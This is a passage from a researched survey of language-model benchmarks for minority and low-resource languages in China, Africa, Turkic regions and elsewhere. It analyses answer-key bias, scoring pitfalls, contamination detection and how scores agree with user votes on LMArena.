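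Even with the examples, Qwen-2.5-72B scored barely above chance in Tibetan, compared with 84.7% on the Chinese version. That gap is far too large to come from the answer format alone. Claude ranked first without examples, but it may have had an advantage because it had drafted the translations. Gao and colleagues could check this by comparing its lead on drafts the experts approved unchanged with its lead on those they rewrote.

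These results no longer describe the best models. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 31.0% on TLUE's exam questions, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 81.9% on CMiLBench's Tibetan questions from the same Chinese source. Differences in the questions and prompts are unlikely to explain the 51-point gap. Neither set tests Tibetan culture, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as TLUE's main limitation.

### High safety scores without comprehension

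CMiLBench's safety tasks are multiple-choice questions about discrimination, values, people's rights, business rules and the safety of particular services. Li and colleagues write that foundation tasks had the highest scores, but in their results safety tasks have a higher average in every language. Some of the highest safety scores came from models that could hardly read the questions.

| Model | Tibetan, safety | Mongolian, safety | Uyghur, safety |
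|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7 | 71.0 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.3 | 69.5 | 37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.4 | 51.9 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.6 | 33.4 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.5 | 18.8 | 68.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 21.1 | 41.8 | 9.8 |

Mistral-7B scored 68.6 for safety in Uyghur but 25.4 on the Uyghur foundation tasks. It even scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1 on the questions about values. Qwen2.5-32B scored much higher for safety in Tibetan and Mongolian than in Uyghur, although its reading performance is best in Uyghur.

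An uneven answer key could produce such results. If B were the right answer to 70% of the questions, a model that always chose B would score 70% without reading anything, and one that always chose A might score 10%. This would explain why Qwen2.5-32B got 94.5% on the Tibetan business questions while Mistral got 5.1% on the Mongolian ones. The right options might also stand out in other ways, such as being longer. Rerunning the test with shuffled options would show whether their order matters.

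Low scores are ambiguous too. GLM-4-9B got none of the 97 Uyghur questions about service safety right, which is almost impossible by guessing, so it may have refused to answer or replied in an unusable form. GPT-4o scored 32.9% on TLUE's safety questions, below the chance level of 36.7%, but it gave a usable answer to only 65% of them and got half of those right. The model may not have understood the questions, though Gao and colleagues describe such scores as a failure of safety alignment, meaning that the model's training to avoid harm doesn't carry over to Tibetan.

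A model could understand the questions, answer them correctly and still behave unsafely. One Uyghur question asks which of four acts is illegal: studying the chemistry of metals, collecting old coins, printing one's own name on banknotes or researching their security features. A model that answers correctly might still help someone forge money. Testing whether it would refuse requires sending it harmful requests in Uyghur and having Uyghur speakers read the replies.

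The questions also reflect the rules of a particular country. They come from *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), which uses a Chinese classification of risks. *ChineseSafe* (2024), a different test with about 205,000 examples, is explicitly designed to match content moderation on the Chinese internet. That standard is sensible for a company that has to comply with Chinese rules, but for Tibetan or Uyghur speakers elsewhere, a model that avoids a restricted political subject may be unhelpful rather than safe. Translating the questions keeps the original standard, so a high score measures agreement with that standard, whether or not speakers of the language share it.

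### Reading signs and documents in photographs

A test can use local material without requiring unusual knowledge if the input contains the answer. *TVQACML* (Sha, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses 8,000 images containing text, such as signs, menus, forms and book covers. Native speakers wrote 32,000 questions about the text in eight languages: Standard Chinese, Korean, Sichuan Yi, Tibetan, Mongolian, Uyghur, Kazakh and Zhuang. Other annotators answered the questions independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements.

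Unlike CMiLBench, TVQACML also includes human scores, from five native speakers per language. Scores are in chrF, which works like chrF++ but compares only characters. The table shows the two models with the highest average scores when tested without solved examples.

| Language | Native speakers | Qwen-VL-Max | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen-VL-Max as a share of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
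| Chinese | 88.1 | 67.8 | 60.3 | 77% |
| Zhuang | 78.6 | 66.6 | 61.8 | 85% |
| Tibetan | 74.5 | 54.7 | 53.5 | 73% |
| Korean | 67.8 | 52.8 | 49.5 | 78% |
| Mongolian | 62.3 | 26.6 | 36.0 | 43% |
| Kazakh | 60.2 | 36.8 | 42.5 | 61% |
| Sichuan Yi | 57.9 | 39.2 | 32.4 | 68% |
| Uyghur | 51.2 | 42.0 | 23.7 | 82% |
| Average | 67.6 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 71% |

Qwen-VL-Max scored 13 points lower in Uyghur than in Tibetan, but this may not mean that it reads Uyghur less well, because native speakers also scored much lower in Uyghur. Relative to them, the model did better in Uyghur than in Tibetan. Its clearest weakness is Mongolian, where it reached less than half the human score.

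Native speakers score well below 100 partly because chrF compares wording. For one Yi question about who published a book, the expected answer is a full sentence giving the title and publisher. A person who wrote only the publisher's name would be right but would lose many points. Some questions may also be unclear, particularly in Uyghur, where the best of the five speakers scored only 53.4.

The models' most common difficulty was reading the text in the images. They often skipped whole words on Uyghur and Mongolian street signs and had trouble with scripts that run from right to left or top to bottom. They also misread tables and sometimes took the answer from the wrong part of the image.

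Sha and colleagues then trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, on the 70% of the data reserved for training. Its average score rose only from 26.4 to 28.4, and its Mongolian score from 2.4 to 4.4. A few thousand questions per language are apparently too few to teach a small model to read a new script.

Another of their experiments needs repeating before anyone relies on it. They shuffled the text in the reading task to see whether models used the context, and reported that models without the extra training were unaffected. But nearly every score for those models, in every language, fell by 0.01 or 0.02 points. Scores from separate test runs would normally vary by more than that, and some would rise.

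## Surveys across many languages in other regions

In China's minority languages, most models recognise topics better than they follow details, and they have the most trouble writing. Surveys of other regions also find that recognising topics is easiest, and that models tend to score higher in languages with more text. Their results differ on which skills are weakest, partly because the surveys cover different languages and score the same skills differently.

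### Twenty-two datasets for Africa

*AfroBench*, by Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2025), covers 64 African languages with 15 tasks. It combines 21 existing datasets with a new one, in which the model has to restore the accents and tone marks removed from a sentence.

Combining datasets covers many languages, but unevenly. One translation test includes 58 of the languages, while a test of finding answers in English or French passages includes nine. About 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five datasets. One task may have a higher average score than another because it leaves out the hardest languages.

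Regional averages can hide a large difference between skills when the benchmarks cover different languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives regional averages for three models on topic classification (SIB-200) and reading comprehension (Belebele). On African languages, the models averaged 59.9%, 69.6% and 74.9% in topic classification and slightly more in reading, at 60.6%, 70.2% and 77.0%. But Belebele covers only about half as many African languages as SIB-200. On a fixed set of 14 languages, Gemma 3 27B, one of the three models, scored 74.2% in topic classification and only 62.4% in reading.

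That fixed set is AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version with seven tasks. Ojo and colleagues made it partly to save money, because the full benchmark cost about $2,500 to run on each of the two commercial models. Six of its seven datasets have the same items in every language, which allows much fairer comparisons. The table shows two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025. In the intent task, the model decides what a user wants, such as freezing a bank account. The inference task has the same three labels as the Hebrew inference test.

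| Task | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, African languages | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 86.2 | 78.4 | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| Topic | 89.2 | 83.0 | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Inference | 89.2 | 66.3 | 88.5 | 67.5 |
| Knowledge | 88.0 | 63.1 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics | 88.8 | 57.3 | 82.4 | 59.9 |
| Translation | 70.2 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 47.3 |
| Average, including reading | 85.1 | 66.0 | 81.0 | 67.0 |

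As in China, performance drops little on topic classification. After correction for guessing, GPT-4o's scores in African languages are about 92% of its English score for topic classification and 91% for intent detection, but only 65% for mathematics, 60% for knowledge and 59% for natural language inference. Translation scores can't be compared this way because chrF++ depends on the target language.

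The gap between English and the African languages appears to shrink from 19 points with GPT-4o to 14 with GPT-4.1, mostly because the English average fell. The African average rose by only one point. GPT-4.1 scored 73.9% on the English reading questions, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 93.7%. GPT-4.1 probably gave many answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't use, and it almost certainly didn't know less in English than GPT-4o. On the five tasks other than reading and knowledge, GPT-4.1's English average was almost the same as GPT-4o's and its African average was 3 points higher. The gap on those tasks fell from 19.0 to 15.5 points, a smaller but more believable improvement.

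The scores of two other models on the leaderboard should not count as evidence about African languages. Llama 4 solved 97.6% of the English mathematics problems but got 11.2% on the English knowledge questions, where guessing gives 25%. Lugha-Llama, which was adapted for African languages, came last with an average of 21.0 on those languages. It averaged only 31.3 in English, so it probably failed to follow the instructions regardless of language.

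The leaderboard scores Azime and colleagues published in October 2026 are all for models from 2025 or earlier. Current models probably do better, but the scores can't show by how much or in which languages.

### Small models trained for one task

Ojo and colleagues also compared the general models with much smaller ones, most of which they trained on labelled examples of a single task. The small models averaged 70.4 on the tasks where such training was possible, about 12 points more than the best general model.

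The advantage varies widely by task. Small models scored 84.6 at finding names of people, places and organisations in a text, while the best general model scored 50.8. For labelling parts of speech, the scores were 89.4 and 62.8. But the best general models were slightly ahead on topics and inference, and 10 points ahead on the questions with English or French passages.

Labelling names and parts of speech requires following detailed conventions, which a trained model learns from examples and a general model has to infer from its instructions. So part of the small models' lead comes from familiarity with the task. Giving GPT-4o five solved examples raised its score from 54.9 to 62.7 on restoring accents and from 40.7 to 45.0 on finding names. A small trained model is still clearly the better choice for extracting names from thousands of Hausa news articles, but its high score doesn't show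 that it understands Hausa better than GPT-4o.

### Inference, knowledge and mathematics by human translation

Three of AfroBench's datasets come from *IrokoBench*, by Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024). Professional translators put English test questions into 16 African languages, and a coordinator for each language corrected poor translations before the translators were paid. Each language has 250 school mathematics problems, plus test sets of 600 inference pairs and 500 knowledge questions. Swahili already had versions of the inference and mathematics tests.

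Adelani and colleagues found that mathematics was the hardest of the three tasks for the models. GPT-4o's raw scores support this, but correcting them for guessing reverses the order.

| Test | English | Average of 16 African languages | African score as a share of English | Same, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 89.2 | 64.3 | 72% | 55% |
| Knowledge | 87.4 | 60.0 | 69% | 56% |
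| Mathematics | 84.0 | 52.6 | 63% | 63% |

Mathematics has the lowest raw scores largely because a number is harder to guess than one of three or four options. The knowledge test is further evidence that mathematics is not especially sensitive to a change of language. One of its five subjects is elementary mathematics, with four options per question, and GPT-4o scored 88% on it in English and 75.1% in the African languages. Its score fell from 98% to 54.3% in microeconomics and from 93% to 55.6% in geography. Numbers look much the same in every language, while a question about inflation depends on specialised words that a model may rarely have seen in Luganda. Each subject has only 100 questions, but these gaps are too large for that to matter much.

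The inference average is also too low, because something appears to be wrong with the Lingala items. Guessing gives 33.3%, and all five models with detailed results scored between 32.0% and 33.5% in Lingala. They did no better when software first translated the items into English. GPT-4o can evidently read Lingala, since it got 61.0% on the knowledge questions and solved 51.2% of the mathematics problems in that language. The answer key probably doesn't match the sentence pairs. Without Lingala, GPT-4o's inference average rises from 64.3% to 66.4%, and its corrected share of the English score rises from 55% to 59%. Its scores on the three skills then fall by similar amounts relative to English.

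The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Both African surveys tried several wordings and reported each model's score with its best one. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o averaged 54.8% across five wordings but scored 60.0% with the best. A user who writes a single prompt would usually see the lower figure.

### School questions in Turkic languages

For *TUMLU* (2025), Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues collected 38,139 multiple-choice school questions in eight Turkic languages, including Kazakh and Uyghur. The questions come from local books and websites, so they don't have the unnatural wording of translations. Native speakers checked a sample from each subject. In languages where teachers and students had written the questions, such as Azerbaijani, about 10% were invalid or had wrong answers.

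The group tested 12 models on a smaller, checked set with up to 100 questions per subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 79.0%. Its weakest subject in most of the languages was native language and literature. In Karakalpak, a language of Uzbekistan, it scored 42.2% in that subject and 95.6% in physics. A model can answer many physics questions with knowledge it learned in English, but not questions about Karakalpak grammar or writers.

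All 12 models scored higher in Kazakh than in Uyghur, as on MultiBLiMP's sentence pairs, and Kazakh's use of Cyrillic is probably part of the reason here too. The Kazakh mathematics questions are also easier, since they cover only middle-school topics, but this makes little difference. On the four other subjects the two languages share, Claude still scored nearly 13 points higher in Kazakh. The remaining subjects may also differ in difficulty, which is why Isbarov and colleagues warn against comparing languages.

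Comparisons between scripts don't have this problem. The group converted the questions in four languages to a second script and tested three models on both versions. The word counts are from FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text.

| Language and script | Words in FineWeb2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh, Cyrillic | 1,837 million | 82.7 | 64.3 | 58.5 |
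| Kazakh, Latin | 0 | 78.0 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| Crimean Tatar, Latin | 21 million | 80.0 | 61.8 | 49.8 |
| Crimean Tatar, Cyrillic | 2 million | 66.1 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| Uzbek, Latin | 617 million | 68.6 | 50.4 | 36.9 |
| Uzbek, Cyrillic | 492 million | 67.9 | 51.1 | 39.4 |
| Uyghur, Arabic | – | 70.8 | 56.1 | 42.2 |
| Uyghur, Latin | – | 64.5 | 53.4 | 36.0 |

In Kazakh and Crimean Tatar, all three models did better in the script with more text. In Uzbek, which has similar amounts of text in both scripts, the scores were also similar. MiLiC-Eval lacks this kind of comparison, which gives a rough idea of how much Kazakhstan's planned change of alphabet might lower models' scores. Claude lost about 5 points on Kazakh in Latin letters, and Gemma lost about 12. Claude's small loss shows that a model can transfer most of its reading ability to a script in which it has seen almost no Kazakh.

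Llama 3.1 70B is an exception. It scored 28.5%, close to guessing, on the Uyghur questions in Arabic script and 41.3% on those in Latin script, although nearly all Uyghur text is in Arabic script. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.0% in Arabic script, so the larger model may have had trouble with the answer format rather than the language.

Models again wrote much worse than their multiple-choice scores suggested. When they explained their answers to Crimean Tatar questions, language-detection software classified only a small part of the text as Crimean Tatar. Most of it mixed the language with Turkish. The software also often classified Kazakh answers in Latin letters as Tatar. Such software confuses related languages, so the exact shares are doubtful, but the mixture resembles the switching between Kazakh scripts in MiLiC-Eval. In both cases, a model that understands a question may answer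 in a form its user wouldn't choose.

### Harder mathematics in 18 languages

The gap is much smaller in *PLURAMATH* (2026), where Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues tested 27 models on mathematics problems in 18 languages. These range from Hindi and Polish to Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia, and Upper and Lower Sorbian, which together have about 20,000 speakers in Germany. Software translated 500 problems into each language, and native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science corrected the translations. They revised all 500 in Kazakh but only 14 in Ukrainian, which suggests that skipping this check would be risky in a smaller language.

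On average, the models scored only 2.15 points lower in these languages than in four high-resource ones. The gap was 0.67 points in Greek and Polish but 4.86 in Chuvash and Amharic. On IrokoBench, by contrast, GPT-4o scored 26 points lower in Amharic than in English.

Much of this disagreement comes from the scoring. PluraMath has four levels of difficulty, from school problems to olympiad problems, and each level counts twice as much as the one below:

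score = (1 × low + 2 × medium + 4 × high + 8 × top) / 15

The two easier levels make up only 20% of the total score. GPT-5.4 averaged 16.2% in the high-resource languages and 15.7% in the new ones. Since most models solve few of the hardest problems in any language, a poor grasp of Amharic mainly lowers their scores on the easier levels. A fall of 24 points on both easier levels would lower the total by only 4.8 points, almost exactly the gap in Amharic. The two surveys may therefore have found effects of similar size.

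Hämmerl and colleagues also limited each answer to 2,000 tokens, including the reasoning, and many models reached the limit before finishing. Text in Amharic, Hindi and Odia takes more tokens, so the limit is stricter when a model reasons in those languages, and some of the gap could come from tokenization. The models' scores were associated with how well they followed instructions, such as putting the final answer in a box, so it is again hard to separate mathematical ability from finishing in the required form.

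### Whether translation into English helps

The surveys' results also differ on whether machine-translating questions into English first improves a model's performance. On IrokoBench's mathematics problems, translation raised Gemma 2 27B's average from 28.5% to 46.1% but lowered GPT-4o's from 52.6% to 42.6%. In PluraMath, translation into a high-resource language rarely gave consistent gains. Both surveys used translation models from the NLLB family.

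Translation may help only when the translation software handles a language better than the model does, which would reconcile these results. GPT-4o usually handled the African languages better than NLLB did, but not Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. In Ewe, translation raised GPT-4o's mathematics score from 8.8% to 23.6%. Most of PluraMath's languages have far more text available than Ewe, so models would gain less from translation.

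Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, is another case where translation helps. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) class it among the languages with too little text for direct training to be practical. They built a translation system for it and had a language model work in English, which raised accuracy by about 14% compared with asking in Inuktitut.

### Europe and the Americas

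Few comparable results exist for Indigenous languages of the Americas. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a vocabulary benchmark for a very large number of languages, covers five Salishan languages of North America, but only with word translation. Azime and colleagues report broader regional figures. The table gives the lowest and highest average among Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

| Region | Topic | Reading |
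|---|---|---|
| Africa | 59.9–74.9 | 60.6–77.0 |
| Americas and Oceania | 69.5–82.9 | 62.3–80.7 |
| South Asia | 81.5–86.7 | 78.6–84.7 |
| West and Central Asia | 85.3–87.7 | 83.3–87.5 |
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 85.1–88.2 | 87.2–92.6 |
| Eastern Europe | 85.0–88.0 | 86.2–92.8 |

The score for the Americas and Oceania probably overstates how well models handle Indigenous American languages. The group also includes Haitian Creole, which takes most of its words from French, and Pacific languages such as Māori. The European averages are even less informative about minority languages because they mostly cover national languages such as French and Polish.

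Researchers can choose from many more tests for Basque. *La Leaderboard* (2025), which compares models in the languages of Spain and Latin America, lists 11 Basque datasets as original rather than translated, including 16,000 exam questions. It also has translated and original reading tests, so a researcher could check whether the two kinds rank the same models differently. *IberBench* (2025) combines 101 datasets in languages that include Basque and Galician. As with AfroBench, an average from such a collection is useful for comparing models in Basque, but it can show whether a model is better at Basque or Galician only if both languages have the same items.

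### What the amount of text explains

In most of these surveys, scores are higher for languages with more available text. Among the 14 languages in AfroBench-Lite, Swahili has the highest scores and the most text in the web collection that Ojo and colleagues used (over 2.4 gigabytes), while Wolof has the lowest scores and the least text (5 megabytes). In PluraMath, the rank correlation between a language's scores and a four-level classification of its resources was 0.65.

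Scores are much less closely related to the amount of text in a language when the questions differ. Uzbek has almost 50 times as much text in FineWeb2 as Crimean Tatar, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 11 points lower in Uzbek when both languages were written in Latin script. The Uzbek questions imitate university entrance exams, and Crimean Tatar is close to Turkish, so what a model has learned from Turkish can help it understand Crimean Tatar.

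Related languages seem to matter in Africa too. Adelani and colleagues describe five languages, each with fewer than 50 million characters of text, as the weakest. GPT-4o's scores on these five fall into two groups.

| Language | Family | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | Bantu | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Luganda | Bantu | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| Twi | other Niger-Congo | 43.2 | 31.2 |
| Wolof | other Niger-Congo | 37.8 | 28.0 |
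| Ewe | other Niger-Congo | 33.6 | 8.8 |
| Average of 16 languages | | 60.0 | 52.6 |

Lingala and Luganda are close to the average in mathematics, and Lingala is also close to it in knowledge. Both belong to the same branch as Swahili, Zulu and several other languages with more text, and this relationship may help a model process them. The pattern is weak because there are only five languages, and the amounts of text below 50 million characters may also differ.

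Script explains little of the difference in scores among these African languages. Amharic has its own script, yet GPT-4o scored 59.8% on the Amharic knowledge questions, which is about average, while Ewe, Twi and Wolof all use Latin letters.

Some differences in scores may come from the test. GPT-4o solved 68.8% of the mathematics problems in French and 78.8% in Swahili. It is unlikely to be worse at French, which has far more text, so errors in the French translations or in the scoring of French answers may have lowered the French result. The translators for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked from French, so any errors in the French problems could have carried over into those versions.

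Wealth and politics also affect how much text a language has online. Zamir and colleagues note that Icelandic has a strong online presence despite its small population, while Saraiki, a language of Pakistan with millions of speakers, has little. In *Where Are We?*, Adebara, Toyin and colleagues attribute much of the shortage of African text to policies that favoured foreign languages. A language used in schools and government is likely to have more websites, more professional translators and more labelled training data. Any of these could raise models' scores in that language, so the correlation between text and scores can't show how much a model would gain from more text alone.

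Training a model on more text is a better test. Zamir and colleagues did this for Māori and for Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and their models scored about 12% higher on average over 12 benchmarks than strong multilingual models. Their 4-billion-parameter models also beat Gemma 3 27B in both languages. More text in a language can make up for a much smaller model, as it did for writing in the Chinese experiments. But they also had a language model rewrite the training text, added machine translations from English and trained the models to follow instructions in both languages. To find out how much the original Māori and Chichewa text contributed, they would have to train a version on that text alone.

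## Audits of the benchmarks and checks against users' judgments

A model's score depends partly on the test, so some researchers have examined the tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Claude Opus 4.6 read each benchmark's paper and recorded the languages, the tasks and whether the items were translations. People then checked these records against the papers.

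### Which languages get which tests

The group sorted the tasks into 15 categories, such as translation, mathematics and safety. The ten languages with the most resources have tests in a median of 14 categories, while the 160 low-resource languages usually have tests in only one to three. If each dataset is counted once for every language it covers, translation and classification make up more than half of the entries for the languages with the least data, and safety makes up 1%.

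The 51 benchmarks don't include MiLiC-Eval, MultiLoKo or MultiBLiMP, while about 15 of them are specifically for Indian languages. The regional figures therefore partly reflect which benchmarks the group chose. MiLiC-Eval alone would give each of its four languages tests in at least five categories: classification, question answering, text generation, translation and mathematics. But adding a few benchmarks wouldn't close a gap as large as 14 categories against three.

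The share of benchmarks that are translated depends on whether one counts entries, datasets or papers. Translations from English make up 56% of the entries but only 35% of the datasets, because a translated dataset tends to cover more languages than a native one. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts papers and reports that 61.4% of benchmarks from 2021 to 2024 used untranslated text. The count of entries is more relevant to a speaker of a small language because it shows what kind of test that language is likely to have. For the languages with the least data, only about 20% of entries are native.

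Even the overall native share of 36% may be too high, because Uppadhyay and colleagues name IrokoBench as an example of a benchmark created from scratch, although its questions are translations from English.

Of the 51 benchmarks, 17 report what their annotators were paid, and only eight describe the annotators' background, such as where they come from or how educated they are. Without these background details, a reader can't tell whether the people who wrote a test use the language the same way as the people it is meant to represent.

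### Looking for leaked test items

If a model's training data contained the test items (contamination), the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. This matters most in a language with only one test, because there is no other score to compare. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers must look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour. Uppadhyay and colleagues applied two methods to seven open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

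The first method, STAMP, used a large Qwen model to rewrite each test item in nine ways without changing its meaning. A model that does reliably better on the original wording than on the rewrites has probably seen the original. The group flagged a combination of model and language if the difference between the original and the rewrites was large enough to arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

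The other method, the Data Contamination Quiz (DCQ), tests whether a model recognises the exact wording of an item. GPT-4.1 made four altered copies of each item by replacing words with synonyms. If the original is "A baker sells twelve loaves each day", a copy might have "every day". The model must pick the original from the five versions, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. Models often favour one position in a list, so the group first measures this bias in a round without the original. It then places the original in positions the model tends to avoid.

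| Test | Released | Model–language pairs flagged by STAMP | Original picked in DCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (do two sentences mean the same?) | 2019 | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2022 | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM (the same in African languages) | 2024 | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| IndicParam (knowledge, Indian languages) | 2025 | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Global MMLU | 2024 | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| FLORES | 2021 | 1.2% | – |
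| INCLUDE | 2024 | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU (knowledge, Indian languages) | 2024 | 0.0% | 21.7% |

Both methods point to contamination in PAWS-X and MGSM. The evidence for AfriMGSM is less clear because it includes the English originals. In the quiz, the models recognised 45.7% of those but only 15.3% of the items in other languages, so some of the 21.0% that STAMP flagged may come from the English items.

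With a 5% threshold, STAMP should flag about 5% of combinations even if no test has leaked, so its 4.3% rate for IndicParam is no evidence of contamination. The three models flagged on IndicParam all came out months before the benchmark. They could have seen the exam questions it draws on, but chance explains the result equally well.

Rates far below 5% suggest that the method misses some leaks. STAMP flagged 15 of the 1,252 combinations of model and language in FLORES, though chance alone should have produced about 63 flags. Perhaps models do better on the Qwen rewrites than they otherwise would because a similar model wrote them, so a model could have been trained on the original sentences and still do no better on them than on the rewrites.

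Earlier studies that used other methods flagged all seven models they tested for contamination with FLORES. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what the methods measure, since a model can have seen a text without remembering it well enough to benefit. I would treat FLORES as probably contaminated, at least in English, though the effect on scores is unknown.

### Why small languages are harder to check

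Both methods depend on another model writing good sentences in the language under test. If Qwen writes poor Amharic, its rewrites may differ from the original in meaning or difficulty, which can hide a real effect of memorization. Bad rewrites can also make the original look easier than it is, which would falsely suggest memorization.

The quiz has a similar problem. In writing the altered copies, GPT-4.1 changed 48.1% of the text on average in English items from Global MMLU, but only 5.8% in Amharic items from AfriMGSM. When the copies are almost identical to the original, even a model that has seen the item can hardly pick out the original. In eight of the 85 combinations of dataset and language, the copies were too similar for the quiz to work. Misspelled copies are easy to reject, which makes a model seem to recognise items it has never seen.

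The wording of the quiz also matters, because the prompt names the dataset. The models received the same 100 English mathematics problems under two names, AfriMGSM and MGSM. Gemma-3-12B's result changed by 23 points, and the average change was 9.7 points. Differences of this size between models or languages therefore mean little.

A low contamination rate in a small language may only mean that the detection method doesn't work in that language. Before relying on the method, researchers could train a small model on half of a test's items in that language and check whether the method distinguishes them from the other half.

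### How exposed MiLiC-Eval is

MiLiC-Eval takes its encyclopaedic sentences from FLORES, whose English text has been public since 2021. This is most likely to affect scores for translation into English, where the public sentence is the expected answer. A model that understands a few words of a Tibetan sentence might recall the rest from the English version.

The published scores are consistent with the models having memorised the encyclopaedic sentences. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-12B both scored about 4 points higher when translating these sentences from Uyghur into English than when translating the dialogues. But the dialogue sentences lack context, which could also explain the gap. Testing the same models on a few hundred new encyclopaedic sentences translated into Uyghur would show how much of the gap comes from memory.

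A different risk for the other translated tasks is that models may have been trained on the Chinese originals. The mathematics problems, for example, come from Wanjuan, a collection made for training language models. If a model has memorized the Chinese problems, its Chinese score is too high and the gap between Chinese and Uyghur looks larger than it is. Memorization might also raise the Uyghur score, since Feng Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that contamination in one language can affect scores in another.

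The headline task uses news from after March 2024, which keeps its articles out of the training data of older models only. Llama-3.1-8B came out in July 2024, so its training data could include at most a few months of the articles, while Gemma-3-12B came out in March 2025 and its data could include up to a year of them. Anyone with the articles' dates could compare a model's scores on articles published before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. If the model scored clearly higher on the older articles, its training data probably included some of them.

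### What developers report

Uppadhyay and colleagues also checked what developers disclosed about 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 15 of them open and eight closed. Developers reported no results on any multilingual dataset for 35% of the releases and no contamination analysis for 87%.

The group counted only three releases, Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-OSS, as including contamination testing, and all three used methods designed for English. That count may be too high, because the entry for Gemma is "quality reweighting", which sounds like a way of selecting training text rather than a search for leaked items.

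Developers of open models disclosed more than developers of closed ones. They named the languages they had tested for 73% of their releases, while closed developers did so for one of eight. They described the mix of languages in the training data for 60% of their releases, and no closed developer did. Only four of the 23 releases had safety results in several languages: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

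The scores developers report are rarely enough to compare two models. The most popular multilingual tests, INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, each appeared in only four of the 23 reports. MGSM also shows some of the clearest signs of contamination. Developers almost never used AfroBench, IrokoBench or TUMLU.

Uppadhyay and colleagues propose a standard evaluation card on which developers would list the datasets they used in each language and what they did about contamination. If the row for a language like Uyghur were empty, users would at least know that the developer had no evidence to offer for that language.

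### Exam scores and users' votes

A test without leaked items can still measure something that matters little to users. One way to check is to compare its ranking of models with the votes on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Visitors to this website send a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess:

expected share of wins for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

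A model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of its comparisons.

Wu and colleagues compared the Elo ratings of 30 models with their results on several tests in five languages. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Test | Origin | Chinese | French, German, Spanish, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (mathematics) | translated | 0.86 | 0.71–0.85 |
| ARC (school science) | machine-translated | 0.82 | 0.74–0.80 |
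| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | native | 0.68 | – |
| Global MMLU | human-translated | 0.49 | 0.33–0.42 |
| MMLU | machine-translated | 0.47 | 0.30–0.40 |
| XNLI (inference) | human-translated | 0.23 | 0.24–0.59 |
| XQuAD (reading; no French) | translated | 0.11 | 0.15–0.30 |

Scores on the native Chinese exams agree with users' votes better (0.68) than scores on either translation of MMLU (about 0.48). Wu and colleagues conclude that translated tests fail to measure much of what matters to speakers and that localized tests are crucial. But scores on two translated tests, MGSM and ARC, agree with the votes even better than scores on the native exams. A test's content or difficulty seems to affect this agreement at least as much as whether its questions are native or translated.

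The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 30 models. The 95% intervals are very roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for the native exams and 0.1 to 0.7 for Global MMLU. Since both use the same models, the difference between them may be more reliable than these intervals suggest, but it is only one comparison in one language. The gap of 0.01 between the human and machine translations of MMLU is far too small to support the paper's claim that it demonstrates the value of good translation.

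A test can also correlate highly with users' votes without measuring what users want. Wu and colleagues sorted 10,000 user requests in each of six languages and found that 30% to 45% were about writing and only 3% to 7% about mathematics. Yet the mathematics test was among the best predictors of the votes, probably because stronger models tend to be better at both writing and mathematics and the study didn't control for general strength. *Gold vs. Translation* partly controlled for this by including model size and reading scores in its regressions.

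The low correlations for XQuAD may come from its scoring, which is designed for short answers. A chat model that replies in a full sentence can lose points even when users like the reply.

### When the models are about equally strong

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared only models of similar rank to reduce the influence of general strength. They tested Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each in a version that answers directly and a "thinking" version that first writes out its reasoning.

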